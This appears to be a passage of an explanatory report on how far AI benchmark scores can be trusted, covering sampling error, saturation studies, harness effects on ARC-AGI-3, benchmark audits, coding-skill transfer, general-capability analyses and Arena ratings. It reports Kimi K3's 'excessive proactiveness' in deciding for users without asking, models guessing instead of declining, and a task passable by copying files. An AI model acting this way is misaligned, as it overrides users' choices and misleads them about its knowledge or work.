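| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra | about 20 points | about 8 |
| GDPx | 206 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 points | about 7 |
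| Agents' Last Exam | 122 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi 3.1 Pro | 2.5 points | about 12 |

The first two gaps are too large to be due to which tasks happened to be chosen, but the last two could easily be. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher score on GDPx is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the model is better at that kind of work.

This calculation assumes that each model took its own random set of tasks, but both take the same ones, and both tend to pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. A better method is to count only the tasks where their results differ, because the others don't help to separate the models. Suppose two models differ on 73 of the 731 tasks. If they were equally good, each would win about half of the 73, and the difference between their wins would rarely be more than 16. A split of 45 to 28, which is a gap of 17 tasks or 2.3 points, would then be enough to separate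 them. The more alike the two models' results are, the smaller the gap can be. But this method requires both models' results on every task, and companies usually announce only the totals.

A larger benchmark reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't correct for broken tasks or remove the advantage of a model that has seen more of the answers than another.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, used the same kind of calculation to check 60 text-based benchmarks for saturation. For each one, they divided the gap between the first- and fifth-placed models by its standard error. They then converted the result, *R*, into an index between 0 and 1:

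$$S=e^{-R^2}$$

The index is 0.78 if the gap is half a standard error and 0.02 if it is two standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues count anything from 0.7 up as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for benchmark size. The benchmarks had from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, so to stop the largest from dominating, the study replaced the number of questions with its square root. A benchmark with 731 tasks counts as if it had 27. If its top models scored around 80%, it would count as highly saturated even if the first and fifth were 6 points apart. With the full 731, its saturation index would be almost zero. When the researchers used the full numbers, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed at the same saturation level out of five. The study is therefore more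 reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for estimating how many are saturated.

It also tested several common ideas about how to make a benchmark last. Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Neither hiding the test data nor asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made a clear difference. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so, though the effect of size is partly built into the formula, which gives larger benchmarks a smaller standard error.

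The finding about hidden data is weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Hiding the questions can also prevent contamination without preventing saturation, since models may learn to do the work. The finding about experts is limited too, because it concerns how long a benchmark separates models, not whether its answers are right. In SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers had checked the tasks, with three people on each. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* gives another example, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions written by more than 1,000 specialists. Researchers at FutureHouse later found that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

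### How the setup changes a score

The same model can also get different scores on the same tasks, depending on how the testers run it. The Decoder reports that one model's score on GPQA, a multiple-choice test, varied between 74% and 80% with the settings of the software that ran the test. These settings included the wording of the prompt and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are. Small models sometimes score below 25% on GPQA, which is worse than guessing among its four options. Epoch AI explains that these models write their answers in the wrong format and get no credit.

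The harness matters even more when a task takes many steps. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Both changes are much larger than sampling error could explain.

Testers also have to decide how much work a model may do. Many models have a thinking-effort setting, which controls how long they reason before acting. A token budget limits how much they can read and write in total. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, not counting text that the model has already processed, and a model that goes over must submit the work it has done so far. In February 2026 Epoch AI changed its harness, test environments and token limits together, and scores for the same models rose significantly. Artificial Analysis gives no credit to an attempt that runs out of time. Its coding index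 lists each combination of model, harness and settings as a separate entry, which describes what it tested more accurately than the model's name alone would.

Testers can use one harness for every model or choose the one that suits each model best. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the first approach, in which every model gets the same simple program for typing commands. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model makes comparisons difficult, because the testers may end up tuning it to the benchmark. But a shared harness can also be unfair if it suits one company's models better than another's.

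### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with humans. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, used the same minimal harness for every model.

OpenAI objected to this harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from only its past moves and some brief notes. When the record became too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the same two settings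 in its own products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves features specific to one company out of official scoring to keep the comparison fair.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, on games that are not fully public.

| Thinking effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's settings |
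|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher with OpenAI's settings and no extra thinking than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run with OpenAI's settings cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run in the standard harness cost about $26,000. Changing the effort level moved the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by about 3 points with OpenAI's settings, so the benefit of extra thinking also depends on the harness.

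OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol was tested on the standard one, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI mentioned Astra's harness in a footnote, but many news reports, including TNW's own, repeated the comparison without mentioning the harness. Astra is far ahead of Sol with either score.

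The harness matters much more for a comparison with Claude. The same table gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.2%, about 70 points below Astra's. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. It may not have cleared them efficiently, so this doesn't make the two models equal, but much of the gap probably came from the harness.

ARC Prize now publishes both results. The standard harness tests what a model can do with only its own notes. The result with OpenAI's settings is closer to what a customer gets, since any developer can use those settings. Someone choosing between Astra and Claude would need to see each model's result in the harness its own developer recommends.

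A second problem is that OpenAI reports the highest score a model reached at any effort level. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the highest of six scores tends to be somewhat too high. An early draft of the announcement gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% came from a lower effort level.

Other numbers in the announcement changed after publication, according to a Fortune article that TNW describes. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Anka Reuel, a lead author on the saturation study, and fellow Stanford researcher Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune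 that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain each revision. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, so deliberate gaming is less likely to explain all of them.

### Whether the flaws can be fixed

Supporters of benchmarks can reply that people are now finding these flaws and that better models make them easier to find. OpenAI's agents read the instructions, tests and failed attempts for hundreds of tasks, which would once have cost too much. The agents found the same kinds of flaw as the human reviewers in 74% of cases.

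Individuals can audit benchmarks too. Gabor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how well the tests covered each task in Terminal-Bench 2. The tasks had already received an average of three hours of human review each, but Claude gave 15 of them low ratings. Gabor agreed about ten, disagreed about two and didn't feel qualified to judge the other three. In one of the faulty tasks, a model has to recover lost changes to a website and merge them, but finished copies of the files were in another folder, so a model could pass by copying them without merging anything. Gabor worked at the time for Fulcrum, which makes a system for such audits.

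Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a method that combines statistics with a language model to find faulty benchmark questions. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged were faulty. About one in six was a false alarm, so people still have to check the flagged questions.

Tech Jacks Solutions reports that an AI-assisted review of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark found serious errors in about 42% of its problems, and that Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026. Scores went up, but models stayed in broadly the same order, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Even a large number of errors may therefore do little harm to a ranking of models if they affect every model alike.

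However, repairs make it harder to compare scores over time. A FrontierMath score from before June means something different from a later one. Gabor suggests fixing benchmarks continually, as programmers fix software. A benchmark maintainer replied that this would mean constantly rerunning old models, including some that their developers have withdrawn, and that the whole point of a benchmark is to stay the same.

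Epoch AI also reviews other people's benchmarks and labels them "Verified" or "Flawed". In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported four new verdicts, one Verified and three Flawed. Another four benchmarks didn't provide enough information for a verdict, and readers have no good way to judge scores on them. Reviewers can also miss problems. In an earlier review, Epoch AI called SWE-bench Verified's error rate "relatively low", but it now lists the benchmark as Flawed.

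## Whether skill at programming predicts quality elsewhere

Even a programming benchmark with sound tests and no leaked answers would measure only programming. People read more into the score because they expect a model that is good at code to be good at other things too. That expectation is easiest to check within programming. If practice at fixing bugs doesn't help a model finish a half-written function from the same project, there is little reason to think it will help the model write a business letter.

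### A transfer test inside one project

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. Most of them work for JetBrains, which makes programming tools. They took seven open models that other groups had trained to score higher on SWE-bench, using records of AI agents fixing bugs. Each was a retrained version of a public Qwen model, so the researchers could compare it with the original.

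The new tests came from Django, the web framework behind 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model had to write a function from a description, complete a function given its first half, or find and fix a bug the researchers had added to a function. There were 359 tasks of each kind, and Django's own test suite checked the answers. The researchers also used 341 self-contained puzzles from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. If training had made these models better programmers in general, they should have improved on the Django tasks, because SWE-bench draws so heavily on that codebase.

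The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost compared with the original.

| Retrained model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a function | Finish a function | Repair a function | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
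| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified. On the other four tests, 18 of the 28 results got worse and 10 got better. OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B sometimes failed to follow the instructions, which probably explains many of the biggest drops. Without those two models, 11 results got worse and 9 got better, which is close to what chance would produce. The results are therefore good evidence that the training didn't help much elsewhere, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

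Shibaev and colleagues then trained two Qwen models separately on each of the three Django tasks. All six trained models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points, but 13 of their 18 results on other tests got worse. Training on repairs raised the smaller model's repair score from 17.8% to 41.0%, but changed its scores for finishing functions and on LiveCodeBench by only 0.3 points.

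The researchers call the mismatch between what a benchmark measures and the general coding ability people take it to show a "meaning gap". Their example is Qwen3-Coder, whose developers reported results on eight coding-related tests, five of them similar to SWE-bench, and summed them up as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". A blog post then cited the model's 67% on SWE-bench, against 54.6% for GPT-4.1, as proof that Chinese models were winning. Each step exaggerates a little, but together they turn a score for fixing bugs into a claim about which country has the better models.

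An important weakness of the experiment is that the researchers tested the seven models without a harness, so each had to answer in one go, even though it had learned to work in many steps with tools. If the training had made a model better at searching through a codebase, these tests would have missed it. The models were also small, and the groups that retrained them aimed at one kind of task, while the largest developers train for many at once.

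Shibaev and colleagues accept that much stronger models do better on most coding tasks. Their warning is about models that are close in strength or tuned for one benchmark. Even among untuned models, the ranking could change from one task to another. Qwen3-32B scored 23% on SWE-bench Verified against 7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but the older model did better at completing functions, with 60.2% against 43.5%.

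### General capability and "Claudiness"

To check whether programming skill goes with other abilities, researchers need scores for many models on many kinds of test. A common way to summarise these scores is *principal component analysis*. For example, a chart could show each model as a dot, placed by its mathematics and coding scores. If models that are good at one are usually good at the other, the dots lie close to a slanting line, and a model's position along that line gives almost as much information as its two scores.

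Principal component analysis finds this line, called the first component. It is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. The second component does the same for the differences that remain, and so on. The method works the same way with dozens of benchmarks, which are too many to plot on a chart.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the scores behind the group's capabilities index. The first component accounted for about half of the variance in scores across models. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, such as 0.30 for the science questions in GPQA and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. A model therefore gets a high value on this component by doing well on almost all the benchmarks.

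To check whether the other components were more than noise, Epoch AI compared them with components from random data of the same shape. Only the second was large enough to be interesting, and it was borderline. It had positive weights on tests in which a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on tests of vision and on the hardest FrontierMath problems. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models. The five with the lowest values all came from OpenAI.

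This fits a result from Ho and colleagues, who used a single number to predict scores and found that Claude models did worse than predicted on a test involving images. Both analyses use Epoch AI's data, so this isn't independent confirmation. Claudiness also seems to have more to do with working as an agent than with fixing code, since SWE-bench Verified is not among the benchmarks with the largest weights.

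Many of the scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This may make models look more alike than they are and hide small differences such as this one.

### One shared ability or many

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of that work.

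In the history of AI, skill at one task has sometimes carried over to others and sometimes not. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict the next word in ordinary web text and soon beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

A table of benchmark scores can't show whether models improved through one general ability or several separate ones. Suppose a developer releases three models in a row, which score 40%, 60% and 80% on each of three benchmarks, for mathematics, coding and office work. One ability may have improved and raised all three scores, or three separate teams may each have added 20 points to their own benchmark's score with each new model. The table would be the same, so principal component analysis would find a single component either way.

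Scores on programming and other benchmarks may rise together because models have a general underlying ability, or because developers improve each skill separately. A task that no team has worked on could distinguish these explanations, since scores on it would rise with the others only if the ability were general. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and isn't in the training data, then checking whether it correlates with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the unusual tests that people hear about may not be typical.

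An experimenter who trains the model avoids part of this problem by knowing what the model has just practised. Shibaev and colleagues trained small models and found that practice at one Django task raised the score on that task and usually nothing else. Gains therefore seem to depend on what a model has practised, and the strict view that improvement at one task always carries over to others is wrong for those small models. The result doesn't settle the question for the leading models, because brief, narrow training may produce narrow gains even if years of training on varied material produce broad ones.

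Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on making models that work as coding agents, and those models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without extra work. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since a company whose models improved broadly without such data would have less reason to buy it for each industry. But the data they buy might also be producing broad improvement.

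In a contingent world, models can keep improving in all areas as long as developers can pay for it. But abilities that nobody measures or buys would lag, and Reiter fears this is happening to emotional tact.

### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Psychologists have debated a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and proposed a general intelligence, *g*, to explain it. His critics accept the correlations but deny that they have a single cause. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treats AI models as the test-takers and examines how the pattern has changed over time.

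The data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with 42% of the scores available. On five benchmarks with complete results for 19 models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people. Krakauer then split the models by release date and repeated the analysis on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming exercises).

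| Release period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the general factor peaked while every company was improving its models the same way, by making them larger, and weakened when some began to specialise in reasoning. But the fall to 64% rests on only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm it. Saturation could also produce a fall. Once every leading model scores near the top on MMLU and GSM8K, the small differences that remain are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate between tests. When Krakauer instead kept adding new models to the older ones, the share on the same four benchmarks never dropped below 90%.

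It is tempting to compare the 90% here with Epoch AI's "about half", but the share depends on the number of tests. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, and all the scores have the same spread, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the share is about 63% for four tests and 53% for twenty. Epoch AI's analysis had at least 18 benchmarks, so the correlations behind its result may be about as strong as those behind Krakauer's 64%.

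To test whether benchmarks correlate only because newer models are better at everything, Krakauer estimated each model's expected score from its release date, subtracted it, and analysed what was left. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance on the five benchmarks. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its time therefore tends to be unusually good at coding as well.

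Krakauer also subtracted the general component and found that GSM8K still correlated with HumanEval, and MATH with the science questions in GPQA. Correlations between the two groups were mostly negative. Krakauer calls the groups "execution" and "reasoning", which would put short programming exercises closer to school arithmetic than to advanced science.

Arithmetic produces most of the negative correlations, so they don't show that models trade one skill for another. After you subtract a component that weights five tests almost equally, each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, so a model that scores above expectation on one test must score below it on others. The average correlation between the remaining scores should then be about −1/4, and Krakauer found −0.24. The grouping may still be real, but it comes from only 19 models.

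### The size of the model as a hidden cause

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) thinks language models' scores rise together because larger models do better on most tests. Similarly, if you tested children aged 5 to 15 on vocabulary, arithmetic and running, the scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at all three. A method that ignores model size therefore finds one dominant factor, which mostly reflects how big each model is.

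Kearns therefore includes model size in a "structured capabilities model", in which a model's size influences its abilities and its abilities influence its scores, with some measurement error. Kearns fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on held-out tests better than those from an existing method that applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores.

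If this is right, a high coding score is partly a sign that a model is large, and large models tend to be better at other things. The score would be much less useful for choosing between two models of the same size. Developers of the leading closed models usually don't publish how large those models are, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis on them.

Researchers who wanted to put people on the same scale as models had a different reason to doubt that one number is enough, and they split Epoch AI's index into four scales. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both. The four scales cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. Together they predicted held-out scores much better than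 one scale did.

The scale for agent work is the most relevant to programming. The benchmarks that define it include SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, which has freelance projects in animation and design. Skill at repairing software may therefore predict performance on other long computer tasks better than it predicts scientific knowledge. But the researchers had only 6% of the possible scores. Repeated runs also found different sets of scales until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last.

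These studies disagree most about whether a general factor remains after accounting for release date or model size. Krakauer still finds a strong general factor after removing release date, while Kearns finds that the dominant factor disappears after accounting for size. Both could be right, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, so removing the date leaves most of the effect of size in place. They also studied different models. Krakauer used major releases from six companies, including some closed models, while Kearns used open models. The four-scale version doesn't directly contradict Epoch AI's finding that a single dimension describes the scores well, because it added human test-takers and more benchmarks. Nobody has yet run all these methods on the same current models.

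### When mathematics and software disagree

Epoch AI also calculates versions of its index from the benchmarks in a single subject. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version in September 2026. It scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but lower on the software version, 164 to 167, so a buyer who looked only at the general index would have picked the weaker model for software.

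OpenAI had announced Astra as state of the art in software engineering. The 3-point gap is no larger than the later revision to Astra's overall score, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra and Fable 5.1 the same score on its own coding index, where Astra cost about 40% less per task. Astra clearly didn't have a lead in software similar to its lead in mathematics, but it is less certain whether it was worse at software.

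Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' scores in each subject with their overall scores. Most generations did better than expected on software and worse on mathematics, and this longer record makes the pattern more credible. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had mathematics scores within a point of their overall scores. Anthropic may have started to put more work into mathematics, but the article doesn't give a cause.

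GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, ranked first on GDPx, the test of 11 highly skilled fields, but Kan and colleagues call it "bad at SWE" (software engineering). Someone who chose models by their programming scores might have passed it over.

Kan and colleagues also find OpenAI's newest models "extremely unpleasant to work with". They blame very heavy reinforcement learning and poor examples of how to answer. They are guessing from outside the company, but their explanation describes how a developer could raise a model's scores on hard tasks while neglecting how pleasant it is to use.

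### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 77.8% on Program Bench, slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and 42% on SWE Marathon, where Sol scored 39% and Fable 5 scored 35%. K3 was behind both on another coding test, DeepSWE, and the company says it trails them overall.

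Independent tests gave mostly similar results. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third on its Intelligence Index, behind the same two models. K3 also came first on a test of automating business software and second on a test of long office tasks, so in this case a model that was good at programming was also good at other work.

The results for factual reliability were mixed. On a test of general knowledge, K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. But its "hallucination rate" rose from 39% to 51%. This rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

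Converting the percentages into questions makes the change clearer.

| Out of 100 questions | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 33 | 46 |
| Wrong answers | about 26 | about 28 |
| No answer | about 41 | about 26 |

K3 gave only about two more wrong answers per 100 questions than K2.6. Of the answers it did give, about 37% were wrong, compared with 44% for K2.6. So K3 knew more and its answers were slightly more reliable, but it was worse at recognising when it didn't know. Artificial Analysis (2026) had praised K2.6 for declining to answer in those cases. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Artificial Analysis explains that the test's score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals. On that score, K3 improved from K2.6's 6 to 18.

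GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked above K3 overall, had the same weakness. According to Artificial Analysis, its hallucination rate was 92%, and the rate fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. A model can be among the best at difficult work and still almost always guess when it doesn't know the answer, so it helps to check the hallucination rate separately when choosing a model for looking things up.

Moonshot AI also reports a shortcoming that none of these scores would reveal: K3, though very competitive, has "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and Sol. Companies rarely say this about a product on launch day, which makes the admission more believable. But Moonshot doesn't measure the gap or explain its cause in the announcement, and some of it could reflect K3's lower overall ability.

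Moonshot AI gives more detail about a related problem, which it calls "excessive proactiveness". When a request is ambiguous or a small problem comes up, K3 may make a decision for the user without asking. Moonshot AI says this happens because it trained K3 mainly on long, difficult tasks. In many such tasks there is nobody to ask, so a model that stops to check what the user meant may never finish. The same habit is a nuisance when a person is available to answer. Moonshot AI advises users who want K3 to stay within clear limits to write them into its instructions.

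## Whether users can tell which model is better

When test scores don't show a gap like the one Moonshot AI admits in Kimi K3, people have to find it by using the model. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the programmer Sean Goedecke doubts they can do this quickly. His main example is OpenAI's GPT-5, which was received very negatively when it came out in August 2025. Three months later, Goedecke thought GPT-5 and its coding version, GPT-5-Codex, had broken Anthropic's monopoly on coding agents. He preferred GPT-5-Codex for his own work because it got more hard problems right than Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it was slower.

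GPT-5-Codex was a later model derived from GPT-5, so both the product and people's opinion of it had changed. Still, Goedecke took months to form a view of a tool he used for his own job, and he thinks he couldn't have formed it using the quicker methods.

Many people try a new model on trick questions that earlier models got wrong. In Goedecke's example, someone puts a ball in a box and the box in a pocket, and the model has to work out where the ball is. Current models answer that easily, so testers need trickier questions. But strong models sometimes fail a particular puzzle for no obvious reason, so a failure is weak evidence of how good a model is. Drawings of a pelican riding a bicycle are also hard to compare, for example when one model puts the pelican's feet on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels. Some users rely on a general sense of how clever a model seems. Goedecke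 thinks this might work but would be an easy way to fool yourself.

He prefers to test a model by giving it a problem he is already working on while he solves it himself. He loses little if the model fails, and if it succeeds, it may catch something he missed. But he can judge the answer only because he has done the work, so every trial is slow. When he wrote the essay, he hadn't decided whether Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1-Codex was worth the effort.

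Goedecke also thinks people can't rank models that are better than they are. In chess, for example, he would lose both to a program from the early 1980s and to a modern one with twice its rating. Without an objective measure of chess skill, he would have thought programs stopped improving once they could beat him every time. Language models might seem to stall in the same way. He admits that this explanation is "underwhelming", since even strong models still make mistakes that anyone can see.

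### Judging work you couldn't do yourself

In the chess example, a weak player can't tell which of two brilliant moves is better, but he can let the two programs play each other and count the wins. Goedecke rules this out by assuming that there is no objective measure. His argument therefore applies only to work that has no result a non-expert can see.

Users can often tell whether a website works by trying it. Someone who can't program can ask for a booking page and test whether it takes a booking. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes a leaderboard in which users ask for a website and vote on which of two anonymous models made the better one. But a user who can't program couldn't tell whether the site stores customers' passwords safely, so they might vote for the better-looking site even if it is less secure.

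A French reader who knows no Japanese can likewise tell whether a translated novel reads well in French, but not whether it matches the original. Advice is often harder to judge because its faults may take years to appear. A tenant may be happy with a clearly written lease until the first dispute over repairs. Goedecke is most likely to be right in these cases, which also help explain why GDPval pays experts to do the grading.

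The person asking is sometimes a better judge than an expert. A beginner who asks how a loop works, for example, knows whether the explanation made sense. Because the judgment depends on the user, one person's verdict may not hold for another. Itzhak and colleagues found that changing the simulated user reversed which model won.

Comparing two answers can help a non-expert even when neither is easy to check. If two models give different tax bills for the same income, at least one is wrong, and the user can ask an accountant about the line where they differ. This doesn't work when both models make the same mistake.

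### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects these judgements from the public. A user types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena reported in June 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

The site can't simply rank models by their share of wins, because a model that mostly faced weak opponents would look too good. It used the Elo system from chess at first but now uses the Bradley-Terry model, a related method for analysing comparisons between pairs. Each model has a strength, β, and the difference between two strengths gives the chance that one model wins:

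$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

GDPval-AA's ratings use the second version of the formula, in which *R* expresses the same strengths on a chess-style scale. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls this rescaling "purely cosmetic".

Suppose model A is 30 points ahead of model B. Dividing 30 by 400 gives 0.075, and 10 to the power of −0.075 is about 0.841. The chance that A wins is therefore 1/(1 + 0.841), or 54.3%. If B is also 30 points ahead of model C, A should beat C in 58.5% of votes, even if the site has never matched them.

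A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for this to work: the comparisons must be a fair sample, and every model must be linked to every other through some chain of opponents. The method also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. This can fail if, for example, the three models are good at different things and face different requests.

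A 30-point lead, which implies a 54.3% win rate, is too small for one person to notice. If someone compared A and B 60 times, A would be expected to win about 33 times and B 27. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. Distinguishing a 54.3% win rate from chance by the usual statistical standard takes roughly 520 votes. Models at the top of a leaderboard can be even closer. Using ratings from August 2024, realcwl calculated that one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro should beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in 51.87% of votes. Detecting that difference would take about 2,700 direct comparisons.

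Many votes together can therefore show differences that individual voters can't detect. But a lead this small is of little use to any one voter, who would still prefer the lower-ranked model's answer nearly half the time. Two models can also get the same rating when voters strongly disagree about which is better, for example if half of them choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time.

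### Correcting for length and formatting

By 2024, LMSYS, the group that ran the site, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude ranked lower than people's experience suggested. The group suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how it tried to separate style from substance.

LMSYS added four features of each pair of answers to the calculation: their length, and how many headings, lists and pieces of bold text they contained. For length, the formula becomes

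$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}},\qquad z\propto\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}$$

Dividing by the combined length makes a difference of 20 tokens count much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The program estimates γ, the effect of style, together with the models' strengths. If voters tend to pick the longer answer whichever model wrote it, γ accounts for that tendency, so it doesn't raise the wordy models' estimated strengths.

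Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. After the correction, the top model stayed first, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

These results show that voters preferred longer answers, but they don't show that this preference was mistaken. A worked explanation of a mathematics problem is longer than a bare answer and may also be better, so the correction could take away credit the model deserved. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials. The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025 the site stopped applying the correction by default to its web search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there.

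Arena has since corrected for other voter habits in the same way. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes in May 2026 from ordinary conversations in which it had inserted a comparison. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to, so Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

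In 2025, Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million of the site's comparisons and 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 private models on the site in the first three months of 2025. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed its entries.

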